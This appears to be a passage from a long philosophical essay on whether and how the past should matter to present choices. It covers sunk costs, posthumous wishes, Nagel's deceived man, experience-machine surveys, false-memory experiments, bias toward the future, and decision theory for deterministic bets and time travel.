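The usual objection to letting the past guide a choice is that it commits the **sunk cost fallacy**, which means continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. Suppose Erin has paid $80 for a concert ticket that she can't return. A quiet evening at home is now worth $30 to her, and the concert is worth only $20. Subtracting the $80 from both options gives −$50 for staying home and −$60 for going, so she should stay home. The $80 cancels out of the comparison, as Dana's regret did. If Erin goes to get her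 money's worth, she still can't recover the $80, and she has a worse evening than she would have had at home.

Robert Nozick suggested in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that a tendency to honour such costs can be useful. Someone who knows they will feel too lazy to go out may buy tickets in advance, relying on their reluctance to waste money to make them go. They have a forward-looking reason to have the tendency, much as the hitchhiker has a reason to become someone who pays. This doesn't give Erin a reason to go tonight if she would enjoy staying at home more.

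Thomas Kelly goes further in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004). He argues that honouring past costs is not always irrational, because later acts can affect whether a sacrifice was in vain, even though they cannot undo it. People often care about this, particularly when someone else made the sacrifice.

The standard charge of sunk cost fallacy does not apply to someone who values making past work part of a success. Suppose two friends spend a year digging a well, and one of them dies in an accident there. The survivor could finish it or dig another that would serve the village equally well and cost her 20 less. She places a value of 50 on making her friend's work part of something that succeeded. If her friend had never worked there, she would prefer the new well by 20, but because her friend did, she prefers the first one by 30. Her friend's work adds value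 only to the first well, so it doesn't cancel out when she compares the two. She knows that her friend is dead and that the year is gone, so she isn't mistaken about the facts. Someone who thinks her preference is unwise would need an argument about what is worth caring about, which the arithmetic of sunk costs does not provide.

Erin can't defend herself in the same way merely by saying that she doesn't want to have wasted $80, because sitting through a concert she doesn't enjoy won't make the money well spent. Broome's test is whether "going after paying" differs from "going without having paid" in a way that gives her a reason to prefer one. The two might differ in that way if a friend had saved for months to buy her the ticket.

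Even a reasonable wish to redeem past losses can be dangerous. Imagine a general who values a victory at 1,000 lives and thinks each attack will kill 100 of his soldiers and has a 5% chance of achieving it. The first attack has an expected value of 0.05 × 1,000 − 100 = −50, so he should not order it. Now suppose he also values victory at an extra 0.1 of a life for every soldier who has already died in the campaign. After 10,000 deaths, an attack is worth 0.05 × (1,000 + 1,000) − 100 = 0, and each further failure raises the value of the next attack. His preferences are consistent, and each attack may be the best option by his own standards. But a general who knew this about himself would have an additional reason not to start the campaign, and the soldiers he is about to send have reason to object to the weight he gives to past deaths.

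In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) offers an explanation of such behaviour that doesn't appeal to the past itself. He argues that people are so social that they have internalised a desire to tell flattering but plausible stories about their lives. In one example, a game-show contestant prefers a beach holiday to skiing and puts a $50 voucher in the box with the beach holiday. A moment later, the contestant comes to prefer skiing, takes the other box and loses the voucher. This seems foolish, even though each choice fitted the contestant's preferences and expectations at the time. Losing the voucher doesn't seem foolish when it happens because the host's die put the preferred holiday in the less likely box.

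Doody's explanation is that the first contestant could have hidden the misfortune. Taking the box with the voucher would have fitted a story in which the contestant had stable tastes and everything went to plan. The second contestant could not have hidden the misfortune, because the audience knew about the die. Doody suggests that people likewise feel pressure to honour sunk costs when doing so helps them tell a story in which nothing went wrong. On this account, the desire is compatible with the forward-looking rule because it concerns telling a good story, which the agent can still do.

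This explanation fits Erin better than it fits the survivor at the well. Someone who wants a flattering story should be satisfied with a false one if it is plausible and they believe it, so they wouldn't object to a pill that replaced the memory of the abandoned well with one of finishing it. Someone who wants their friend's work to have succeeded would refuse the pill, as Dana did. Most people probably have both motives, and neither they nor an observer could easily tell how much each contributes.

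### Promises and the wishes of the dead

Keeping a promise is the most familiar case of acting on the past. Most promises also have forward-looking reasons to be kept, since people who break them lose the trust of others. Those reasons are absent if a man promises a dying friend that he will scatter her ashes at sea and nobody else knows. The trip is expensive, so if he goes, it is because he promised. His friend may have died comforted because she could tell that he would keep his word, as the driver could tell that the hitchhiker would pay. But she has already had that comfort, and breaking the promise cannot take it away.

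People also try to respect wishes that nobody promised to fulfil. A woman spends her life protecting a forest, and after her death her heirs can sell it for timber. One objection to keeping it for her sake is that the dead feel nothing, so the sale can't disappoint her. One reply is that she wanted the forest to survive, not to feel satisfied, and that wish will come true or fail whether or not she is alive to learn of it.

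Few people think that every past wish deserves this respect. Many of the dead wanted things that the living consider unjust, and most people treat even their own earlier opinions as evidence to weigh, but their earlier promises as closer to binding. The heirs may therefore sell the forest without being confused. But if they keep it for the woman's sake, they must believe that it matters whether a person's wishes are fulfilled, even if the person never finds out.

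## A man deceived about his life until he dies

The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that it matters whether people get what they wanted, even if they never find out. In *Death* (1970), he imagined a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely to his face. The man never learns of it and never suffers as a result. Nagel thought this was still a misfortune for him, contrary to the view that what you don't know can't hurt you. He thought the same of a dead author whose readers come to believe, wrongly, that his brother wrote his books.

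The reply to the sceptic on LessWrong, that someone fooled for ever still hasn't got what they wanted, relies on cases like this. Suppose Ralph is Nagel's deceived man, and Simon has exactly the same memories, beliefs and feelings, but his friends are sincere. We can ask whether Ralph's choices differ from Simon's, whether Ralph has got what he wanted, and whether his life goes worse for him than Simon's. The idleness claim rests on the assumption that the answer to the first question makes the other two unimportant.

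### Two men who make the same choices

Ralph and Simon have the same state of mind at every moment, so if the dependence claim is right, they accept the same invitations, lend the same sums and write the same wills. Ralph's false friends have to do a great deal to keep it that way. If he asks one of them to sit with him in hospital, the friend has to come, or Ralph's memories will no longer match Simon's. If the deception is perfect, Ralph therefore receives nearly everything that friends do for each other, and lacks only the affection and respect that should motivate it.

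Although the two men make the same choices, other people may have reason to treat them differently. Suppose a nurse learns the truth about both when each has a week to live. She has no bad news for Simon, but she has to decide whether knowing the truth is worth a miserable week for Ralph. For that, she needs a view on whether his ignorance has protected him from misfortune or only hidden it from him. So a fact that makes no difference to Ralph's own choices can affect what someone who cares about him should do.

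Ralph got what he wanted if he only wanted to feel liked, but not if he wanted loyal friends. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two theories of well-being that treat cases like his differently. The standard desire theory holds that a person's life goes better when the world is as they want it to be, while a subjective version holds that it goes better when they *believe* that it is.

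Someone can also think that Ralph failed to get what he wanted without thinking that his life went worse. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He feels sorry for her and strongly wants her to recover. She does, but they never meet again and he never hears about it. He got what he wanted, yet it would be odd to say that his own life has gone better. The reply on LessWrong requires only that Ralph didn't get what he wanted, so it can succeed even if the deception did him no harm.

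### Whether an undiscovered betrayal is a misfortune

Some philosophers hold that only experience makes a life go well or badly for the person living it, and that other events matter through the experiences they cause. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, winning a Nobel Prize improves someone's life because it causes things such as pleasure. Likewise, betrayal is usually bad for people because they find out about it or because false friends let them down. Neither happens to Ralph, so on this view he has lost nothing, although his friends have behaved badly. The best-known theory of this kind is hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain.

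| What makes a life go well | Ralph's life compared with Simon's |
|---|---|
| Pleasure and the absence of pain | Equally good |
| Believing that one's desires have come true | Equally good |
| One's desires actually coming true | Worse, if he wanted real friends |
| Facts such as being loved, as well as experience | Worse |

Nagel suggests that people who think only experience counts may have the explanation backwards. If betrayal is bad only because discovering it hurts, it is unclear why the discovery should hurt. The pain makes sense if betrayal is bad in itself. A hedonist can answer that people learn to dread disloyalty because disloyal friends usually harm them, and that the dread persists in the rare cases where they don't. This plausibly explains how people come to have the feeling. It also implies that if Ralph learned the truth, he would be wrong to be upset about all the years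 in which he had felt no ill effects.

Another objection is that it is hard to say when an undiscovered betrayal harms Ralph, since he feels fine throughout. Nagel replies that a misfortune need not belong to a particular moment. He thinks whether a person is fortunate depends on his history and possibilities, not just his present condition. In one of his examples, a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental state of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all his remaining desires. Nagel considers the adult unfortunate because of who he was and what he could have become, even though an actual infant in that condition would not be.

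The injury shows well why present states are not enough to judge a life. It gives less support to Nagel's claim about betrayal, because a hedonist can say that the injured man has lost the richer pleasures he would otherwise have had. Ralph has lost no pleasures, so anyone who pities him must think that something besides experience matters. Nagel's view also explains what would be wrong with breaking the secret promise to scatter a friend's ashes, since he says that breaking a promise to a dying man injures the man himself, even after his death.

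### A machine that supplies the life one wants

Ralph did not choose to be deceived, but in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a deception that people could choose. His experience machine gives people whatever experiences they like, such as writing a great poem or being in love. While connected, they don't remember connecting and believe everything is real. Other people can use the machines too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after anyone else. In the 1974 version, the user comes out every two years to choose more experiences, while in Nozick's 1989 version the choice is for life.

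Someone who values only experience has every reason to connect to the machine, but someone who wants to write a poem, and not just to feel as if they had, has a reason to refuse. After connecting, both would behave identically, as Dana and Colin did after taking the pill that erased the memory of theft. The difference between them shows only when they know what they are choosing. Refusing the machine, like Dana's refusal to steal, is evidence about what people want, but it doesn't refute the equivalence claim.

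Nozick expected most people to refuse to connect to the experience machine. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested this on first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 out of 79 chose reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, also found a majority against connecting, with 29% of participants willing to do so.

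What most people prefer doesn't settle what is good for them, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Nozick's argument as an inference to the best explanation. Many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is supposed to be that reality is valuable in that way. The argument weakens if there are better explanations for why people refuse to enter the machine. Some participants worried about the machine breaking down, and others mentioned responsibilities to their families, although Nozick had asked readers to ignore such things. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's test had rejected some part of the story. Philosophers did no better in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, which found failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

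### People who are told they are already inside

In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had been connected to an experience machine by mistake and had spent their whole life so far in it. *A response to experience machine* (2022), a blog post, quotes the apology and offer they then receive. They can return to their real life, or stay connected and have the operators remove their memory of the conversation. Anyone who stays knowingly chooses to be in Ralph's position.

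De Brigard gave three groups of 24 students different information about their life outside. He told one group nothing about it, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and the third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In another version, he said only that life outside was not at all like the one they knew.

| Study | Situation | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
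| Weijers (2014) | Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A shorter version of the offer | 29% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already inside, no information about real life | 46% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already inside, really a prisoner | 87% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already inside, really a rich artist | 50% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already inside, real life very different | 59% |
| Weijers (2014) | A stranger who has spent half his life inside | 55% |

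De Brigard attributes these preferences to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are. People who think they live in reality want to stay there, and many who think they live in a machine want to stay there too. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, restates the case and adds that an aversion to risk may influence these decisions. He also notes that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in what they do there.

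Status quo bias explains why the answers change when only the starting point changes, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the original refusals. But it doesn't explain everything in the table. If people only preferred the life they had, nearly everyone in De Brigard's group without information would have stayed, yet 13 out of 24 chose to leave. The groups are too small for an exact estimate, and that result is compatible with a true figure anywhere between about a third and three quarters. The prison result is weak evidence of how much people value reality itself, because hardly anyone wants to go to prison.

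*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), a workshop presentation, breaks down the 40-point difference between Nozick's offer and the case of the stranger in Weijers's earlier study. Of those points, 16 came from removing distracting details, 12 from making the choice for a stranger called Boris, and the last 12 from saying that Boris had already spent half his life in the machine. Choosing for someone else may also reduce status quo bias, so the bias could account for more than those last 12 points, but other features of Nozick's story clearly matter too.

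The philosopher Basil Smith objected that, in De Brigard's experiments, leaving the machine would also mean losing every relationship one had. In his 2018 study, Weijers asked 140 Americans about a machine that served one person at a time, and 42% thought they should accept a permanent place. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again. The share who thought they should accept rose to 68%, although the machine could offer only imitations of the people they had lost. Much of the value people place on reality may therefore come from the particular people in it. These results have not been peer reviewed, but they suggest that many people would accept imitations of their friends if they couldn't have the real ones.

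An attachment to one's present life may also not be a bias. Weijers defines status quo bias as an *inappropriate* preference for things to stay the same. A woman who refuses to swap her marriage for an equally happy one with a stranger prefers the status quo, but she can cite the years she and her husband have spent together as a reason. Calling her preference a bias assumes that this history should not count. De Brigard's results are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that people value reality above everything than against the claim that they value their own past.

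Hindriks and Douven also offered people an experience pill instead of a machine, and 53% accepted it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so it doesn't cut them off from the world. So it is more a test of whether people think feelings should suit the situation than of whether they mind being deceived.

### Two lives that feel exactly the same

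Some philosophers avoid the choice between pleasure and reality by comparing two lives that feel identical. Shelly Kagan's 1994 example is a successful businessman whose family loves him and whose colleagues respect him. In a second life he has the same experiences, but everyone is deceiving him for personal gain. If only experience counts, the two lives are equally good for him. Most people think the first is better. In a 2017 experiment by Richard Rowland, more than 90% of participants thought a stranger should choose a real life over an equally pleasant life in a machine.

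Rowland's result is hard to interpret because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equal. Even someone who is nearly certain that only pleasure matters has a reason to pick the real life if they give up no pleasure by doing so. If they have a credence of 0.99 in hedonism and 0.01 in a theory on which real friends are worth 100, the real life has a higher expected value by 0.01 × 100 = 1. Philosophers call this the freebie problem. To measure how much people value reality, an experimenter has to make them give up something for it, as in the original experience machine case.

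Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also object that people may prefer a real life to one inside a machine for moral reasons, and not because it is better for the person living it. Only someone outside the machine can do some good in the world. This objection is weaker in Ralph's case because he and Simon both live in the real world, work at the same jobs and give the same amounts to charity. Anyone who thinks Simon's life is better for him needs a different reason.

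### A childhood illness that never happened

If Ralph's choices depend on what he believes about his past, then changing someone's beliefs about their past should change what they do, even if the event never occurred. Geraerts, Bernstein and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*. They asked 180 students at Maastricht University to rate from 1 to 8 how confident they were that various events involving food had happened to them before they were ten. A week later, they told 120 of the students that a computer analysis of their answers showed that egg salad had once made them ill. The other 60 were not told this. All the students were then offered free sandwiches with a choice of five fillings, supposedly as a thank-you. Four months later, a different experimenter invited them to a seemingly unrelated taste test, and 153 came.

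The researchers excluded five students who might really have been ill. Of the remaining 117 who had received the false story, 41 came to believe it, and their confidence rose by an average of 3.29 points. Another 58 became no more confident. At first, believers and disbelievers both ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches than the students who hadn't heard the story. Four months later, the believers ate fewer than either other group. The groups didn't differ in how much of the other fillings they ate.

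Even the disbelievers avoided egg salad at first, which suggests that a false story can change behaviour without changing beliefs. Geraerts and colleagues think that hearing the story may have reminded everyone what it feels like to be ill. This is compatible with the dependence claim, because disgust is also part of a person's present state. The later result needs some caution because the researchers chose at random who heard the story but not who believed it. Students who were already less keen on egg salad may have found the story easier to believe.

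Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold (2015) combined eight experiments of this kind with 1,369 participants. In their statistical model, false belief fully accounted for the link between hearing a suggestion and changing one's preference for the food. The experiments measured what people reported, however, and actual eating is a harder test. Scoboria, Mazzoni and colleagues counted only two earlier studies that had measured behaviour beyond what people said. In their own experiment, according to *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories*, people who had come to believe that spoiled peach yogurt once made them ill ate less peach yogurt in a taste test a week later. *The persistence of false beliefs* (2008) also found an effect on actual food choices. The false beliefs and their consequences were weaker after two weeks but had not disappeared.

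"Belief" may be too strong a word for some of these changes. A systematic review, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, notes that participants' confidence rarely rose above the middle of the scale, so many may only have become less sure that the event *hadn't* happened. That can still change a choice. Suppose someone gains 10 units of utility from enjoying an egg salad sandwich, but loses 50 if egg salad makes them ill. If their credence that it does is 0.1, eating the sandwich has an expected utility of 10 − 50 × 0.1 = 5. If their credence is 0.3, the expected utility is −5.

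### How often people remember what didn't happen

Of the 41 people in the egg-salad experiment who believed they had been ill, only 3 said they remembered it. False memories are harder to produce than false beliefs, and psychologists disagree about how often experiments have produced them.

*Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) reviews the best-known method of planting false memories. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 students four stories about their childhood that had supposedly come from a relative. Three were true. The researchers had invented the fourth, in which the student got lost in a shopping mall at about age five. About a quarter of the students came to remember it in full or in part. In 2023, Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 123 people. Trained coders judged that 35% had a false memory, mostly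 a partial one. Only 14% said they remembered the event, while another 52% believed it had happened but couldn't remember it.

Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin then reanalysed the transcripts. They divided the invented story into six main details, such as crying and being found by an older woman, and found that people with supposed false memories had recalled fewer than two of these details on average. About half had described another experience that might have been real, such as getting lost somewhere else. Andrews and Brewin concluded that the true rate of false memories might be as low as 4%. They explained in Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* that their findings raise questions about claims in court that false memories are easy to create.

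Loftus and others replied that genuine memories also contain mistakes and omissions, so a memory can be false even if it includes parts of a real event. Murphy and a colleague added that some of the six details, such as the child's exact age, seldom come up when people tell stories naturally. The disagreement is partly about how much of an event someone must recall before it counts as remembering. That matters a great deal to a jury, but less for explaining people's choices. If belief without memory is enough to put people off egg salad, the 52% may matter more than the 14%.

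Replications are also rare in this field. *Open science practices in the false memory literature* found only 15 among 388 publications from 2015 to 2023. The rate of false beliefs and memories also varies with the suggested event. In *The effect of plausibility and suggested event frequency* (2026), it ranged from 9.1% for an implausible event that supposedly happened repeatedly to 52% for a plausible one that supposedly happened once.

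Warning people may not help much. In *Trained but still tricked* (2025), researchers told participants that they had earlier confirmed five events from their past, although one of the five was false. Some participants then received training in working out where their memories came from, while others did an unrelated task. When the researchers repeated the procedure, 20.4% of the trained group and 22.3% of the others reported a false belief, while 5.1% of the trained group and 2.9% of the others reported a false memory. A traveller to Shangri La knows which memory to distrust, but these participants had to work out which of the five events was false.

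### Pain that is already over

Ralph wants his friends' past kindness to have been sincere, but people may not care about everything in their own past. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines waking up in hospital with no memory of the day before. He is there for an operation that surgeons have to perform without anaesthetic, and they give patients a drug afterwards to make them forget it. His nurse can't remember which of two patients he is. One had a ten-hour operation yesterday, and the other will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he was the first patient, although his life would then contain nine more hours of agony.

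This preference suggests that people don't care about pain once it is over. But Parfit doesn't feel the same about other people's pain. He imagines living in exile and hearing that his mother will suffer for months before she dies, then learning that she has already suffered for months and died. He would find little comfort in her pain being in the past. Someone could also care about a past achievement they had forgotten. A novelist with amnesia might hope to learn that she had already written a great novel rather than that she was about to write a mediocre one.

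Experiments only partly support this picture. Lee, Hoerl and colleagues, in *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future* (2020), found that adults and children from the age of seven prefer pain to be in the past and pleasure in the future when the amounts are equal. But participants typically gave up this preference as soon as the past contained more pain or pleasure than the future. Unlike Parfit, most apparently cared how much pain their past contained.

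Philosophers have often assumed that people are biased towards the future only about their own pleasures and pains, not about events such as achievements or failures. Greene, Latham and colleagues tested this in *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias toward the Future* (2021). They confirmed that people prefer their own pains to be over, but found that participants were not always neutral about the timing of other events. Participants' preferences depended on whether an event was good or bad, whether it happened to them or to someone else, and whether it was a matter of pleasure and pain, but no single factor determined them. The contrast between past pains and past achievements is therefore less sharp than the novelist's case suggests.

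Caring about forgotten pain can also change what a person chooses. In a case that the philosopher Tom Dougherty described in 2011, a fair coin has put a patient on one of two courses of treatment. The early course is four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday, and the late course is three hours on Thursday. The patient will forget Tuesday, so on Wednesday he won't know which course he is on. He especially dislikes the risk of a lot of pain, so he treats the badness of pain as the square of the hours it lasts.

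On Monday, a doctor offers to shorten the early course by 29 minutes and lengthen the late course by 30. This reduces the average badness from (5² + 3²)/2 = 17 to about 16.3, so the patient accepts. On Wednesday, the doctor offers to shorten the late course by 29 minutes and lengthen the early one by 30. Whether the patient accepts depends on which pain he counts.

| Pain he counts on Wednesday | Badness if he refuses | Badness if he accepts |
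|---|---|---|
| Future pain only | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Past and future pain | 16.3 | 17.1 |

If he ignores the past, he accepts and, whichever course he is on, suffers one minute more than if he had refused both offers. If he counts all his pain, he refuses. Unlike Dana's regret, his concern for the past doesn't cancel out, because how bad an extra hour is for him depends on how many hours he has already suffered. His attitude to a past he cannot remember therefore affects his choices. The extra minute doesn't prove that he should count past pain, since he could also avoid it by being less averse to risk.

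### A past that matters through recollection

Economists have developed a model in which past events continue to affect a person's well-being, but only through memory. Minardi and Savochkin (2023), in *Time for Memorable Consumption*, consider an agent that plans its consumption over *t* periods and values the whole plan by

V(f) = Σ βᵏ · [u(fₖ) + M(fₖ₋₁, …, f₀)]

where the sum runs from k = 0 to t − 1. Here fₖ is what the agent consumes in period *k*, and u(fₖ) is the enjoyment it gets at the time. M is what it gets in that period from remembering everything it consumed before, and is negative for memories that the agent would rather not have. The factor β, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later periods.

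In a simpler version of the model, the agent needs to carry only a stock of remembered utility from one period to the next. Suppose a holiday gives someone utility of 10 at the time and 4 the next year from pleasant memories, whose value then halves each year. If β = 0.9 and she lives long after the holiday, it is worth 10 + 3.6/(1 − 0.45), or about 16.5. She would choose it over a dinner worth 13 that she would soon forget. If she knew that she would forget the holiday too, it would be worth only 10 and she would choose the dinner.

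Minardi and Savochkin's model is about the pleasures and pains that people get from looking back. They don't claim that all concern for history works this way. They mention a version of Machina's example, in which a mother gives her daughter a treat because her son had one yesterday. Her reason is fairness, whether or not anyone enjoys remembering the treat.

M is called remembered utility, but it depends on what the agent actually consumed. The name fits because the model assumes that memories match what happened. As long as they do, an economist who observes only a person's choices may find it hard to tell whether she values remembering a holiday or having had it. Offering her a false memory of a holiday would help to separate the two, as the pill separated Dana from Colin. The formula also gives Ralph and Simon the same well-being if they consume the same things. An economist could add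 loyal friends to the list of goods, but Ralph would then have fond memories of a good he never consumed, and the model has no term for those.

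## A time traveller who can act on the past

The sceptic on LessWrong set time travel aside as a possible exception and was unsure whether it would change the core of the argument. In that argument, an agent can learn about the past only through records and can do nothing to affect it. A time traveller could observe the past directly and act on what she found. A milder exception doesn't require time travel, since an act can be evidence about the past without causing any of it.

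### A bet on what the past was like

The two theories that differed on Dana's gift to charity also differ on Newcomb's problem, which involves a predictor and two boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the box that may hold $1,000,000, because that choice is evidence that the money is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking the box with $1,000 as well, because the predictor has already settled what the other box contains.

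Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, describe a deadlock between people who take one box and people who take both, in which each side's reasons count only by its own standards. One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, and two-boxers ask why anyone would leave $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky proposes a third theory, which extends causal reasoning to cover correlated computations and also recommends taking one box.

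Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* describes a bet meant to settle the matter. Suppose Alice is certain that the laws of nature are deterministic, and she has to choose one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was one that would cause her to choose Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

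If Alice takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends Bet 2. Causal decision theory notes that she cannot affect the past, so it uses the same credence *q* in P for both bets:

Bet 1: 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

Bet 2: q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Bet 1 is $9 better whatever *q* is, so the causal theory recommends a bet that Alice is certain to lose. In Newcomb's problem, a player who takes both boxes might still find the million. But Alice cannot win the $10, because to win it she would have to take Bet 1 after a past that made her take Bet 2. Her case is therefore a stronger objection to the causal theory than Newcomb's problem.

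Defenders of the causal theory mostly blame its treatment of determinism. *Decision-making under determinism* explains that the theory is supposed to hold fixed everything an agent cannot causally influence, including the past and the laws. But under determinism, the past and the laws together determine what she will do, so nobody can hold both fixed and still compare two choices. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* attributes the problem to the standard account of "what would have happened if", on which the laws would have been different if Alice had chosen differently. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* likewise treats it as a problem for the version of the theory that relies on this account. If this is right, a causal theorist can reject the advice to take Bet 1 without becoming an evidential theorist.

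On the evidential theory, preferences about the past no longer cancel. Suppose no money is at stake, but Alice would like P to have been true, which is worth 20 to her. The causal theory adds 20q to both options, so her wish doesn't affect her choice. The evidential theory adds 20 only to the second option. Dana's regret affected her gift to charity in the same way, but complete knowledge of her own state of mind would have removed the effect. Alice can't remove it this way, because if her state of mind determines her choice and she knew it completely, she would already know which bet she was going to take and would have nothing left to decide.

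In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed concludes that people who deliberate should see themselves as choosing between worlds that differ in their pasts as well as their futures. He grants that the differences will usually be microscopic and of no interest to anyone. *Can you control the past?* goes further and calls the relation a kind of "control", using the example of two identical programs that receive identical inputs and so always act alike. Whether or not "control" is the best word, Alice's choice doesn't make anything happen in the past.

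### Two orders of time

David Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, defines time travel as a mismatch between two measures of time. **External time** is time itself. **Personal time** is roughly what the traveller's wristwatch measures. More exactly, it is the ordering of events in her life that fits the usual pattern, in which memories accumulate, food digests and hair grows. Lewis compares personal time to distance along a winding mountain railway. A place two miles east may be nine miles down the line, and the track may pass the same trestle twice.

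Suppose Marta, a historian, leaves 2026 for the year 1500 and spends an hour on the way. She arrives 526 years before she leaves in external time, but an hour after she leaves in personal time. What she will see in 1500 is therefore in her own future when she sets off, so knowledge of the past can still lie wholly in the present and future if those words refer to personal time. In external time, the claim would be false if she never came back, because she would not have what she learned about 1500 in 2026 or later.

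"History" also becomes ambiguous. When Marta stands in a street in 1500, her schooldays are behind her in personal time but almost five centuries ahead in external time, so her memories of them are records of events that have not yet happened externally.

The idea that the state of the whole world limits what anyone can later learn about the past is harder to defend if time travel is possible. Suppose Dana puts a written confession into a machine that sends it straight from 2026 to 2126. In 2076, the confession is nowhere in the world. Someone who knew the complete state of the world that year might be unable to work out what it says, although a reader will know fifty years later. The light from Tycho's supernova also arrived late, but it was somewhere in space throughout its journey.

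Travel to the past also puts some effects before their causes. In one of Lewis's examples, someone punches a traveller just before he leaves, and the traveller's eye blackens centuries earlier. In such cases, an agent's acts can cause past events.

### One past, which she may have caused

Lewis assumes a single timeline on which every event happens once. In his best-known example, Tim hates his grandfather, who lived until 1957. Tim travels back to 1920, buys a rifle and lies in wait to kill him one day in 1921. There is only one 1921, and Tim was always in it. His grandfather survived that year, so Tim will fail for some commonplace reason, such as a distracting noise or a loss of nerve. He can still *affect* the past, in the sense that 1921 would have been different without him, but he can't *change* it from one way it was to another. Nobody can change the present or the future in that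 sense either.

Lewis thinks Tim can kill his grandfather in one sense, since he has a rifle, training and a clear line of fire, but cannot in another, since the grandfather lived. The journal *Organon F* published a special issue for the fiftieth anniversary of Lewis's paper, and in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, Garrett and Joaquin (2026) report that critics have disagreed with him at every stage. Garrett argues in a separate article that the grandfather's survival limits what Tim can do only because Tim's existence depends on it. On this view, Tim could kill his grandfather's business partner, though he won't, because the partner also lived. Loewenstein, in the same issue, finds Tim's failure more mysterious than Lewis does. Someone who tries to paint a chair red and green all over will fail even if nothing goes wrong, but Tim will fail only if something like a slip or a jammed gun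 stops him, and logic alone can't make that happen.

An agent can decide what to do without settling much of this dispute, because expected utility depends on the probability of success, not on what "can" means. Suppose a chronicle tells Marta that a monastery library burned down in 1500 and that nobody ever saw its books again. She is certain that the chronicle is accurate. She assigns a utility of 100 to preventing the fire and −5 to trying itself. By ordinary standards she would have a 0.9 chance of success, but she knows the library burned, so her credence that an attempt will succeed is 0. Trying therefore has an expected utility of −5.

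The chronicle doesn't record that the books burned. Marta could carry them out before the fire, bury them and dig them up in 2026. If she values their survival at 60 and has a credence of 0.5 that this plan will work, it is worth 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 25. She should aim at something the records don't rule out. If she succeeds, her act will be part of the reason nobody saw the books again.

Nikk Effingham defends a more extreme plan of this kind in *Time Travel: Probability and Impossibility* (2020). In a case quoted by Bourne and Caddick Bourne, his future self arrives, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can change the past or the future, but someone could poison the present Effingham with polonium, make him believe in a war that never happened and send him back in time. The report would then have been mistaken, and only one person would die. Effingham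 thinks this would be rational. Lewis accused evidential theorists of managing the news, meaning that they act to get good news about things they can't control, but the agents in Effingham's case do affect what the news is evidence of.

The old disagreement returns when Marta considers trying to prevent the fire. A causal theorist who asks what would happen if she tried might use the ordinary 0.9 and get 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85, although Marta is certain that if she tries, she will fail. Effingham holds that causal theorists should follow the evidential recommendation when time travel is involved, and can do so for causal reasons. Huw Price thinks that similar cases with foreknowledge reveal a fault in the causal theory. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply to both that a causal theorist can consistently keep to the usual advice. In their view, someone who misses out as a result may look absurd, but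 isn't irrational. That defence is less convincing for Marta than for a player in Newcomb's problem, because she knows she won't get the reward she would be pursuing.

In *Time Travel*, a review of Effingham's book, Miller (2021) reports that Effingham distinguishes chance from credence. Killing one's grandfather has the same chance as any similar shooting, which is more than zero, but a traveller who knows that it didn't happen should give it a credence of zero. Something must therefore stop her, and the chances of whatever could stop her go up, according to *Time Travel*, the University of Birmingham's announcement of the book.

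The effect can be large. Suppose each attempt to prevent the fire has a 0.1 chance of failing for an ordinary reason, and Marta has a 0.001 chance of a fatal heart attack before she begins. If these are the only ways she can fail and she plans a single attempt, the probability of the heart attack, given that she won't succeed, is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.01

If she is determined to try up to five times, the chance that all five attempts would fail for ordinary reasons is only 0.00001, and the probability of the heart attack rises to about 0.99. Effingham applies the same reasoning to everyone. If time machines were widely available, one catastrophe that kept people from using them would be more probable than a separate mishap for each traveller, so he concludes that people should decide not to travel.

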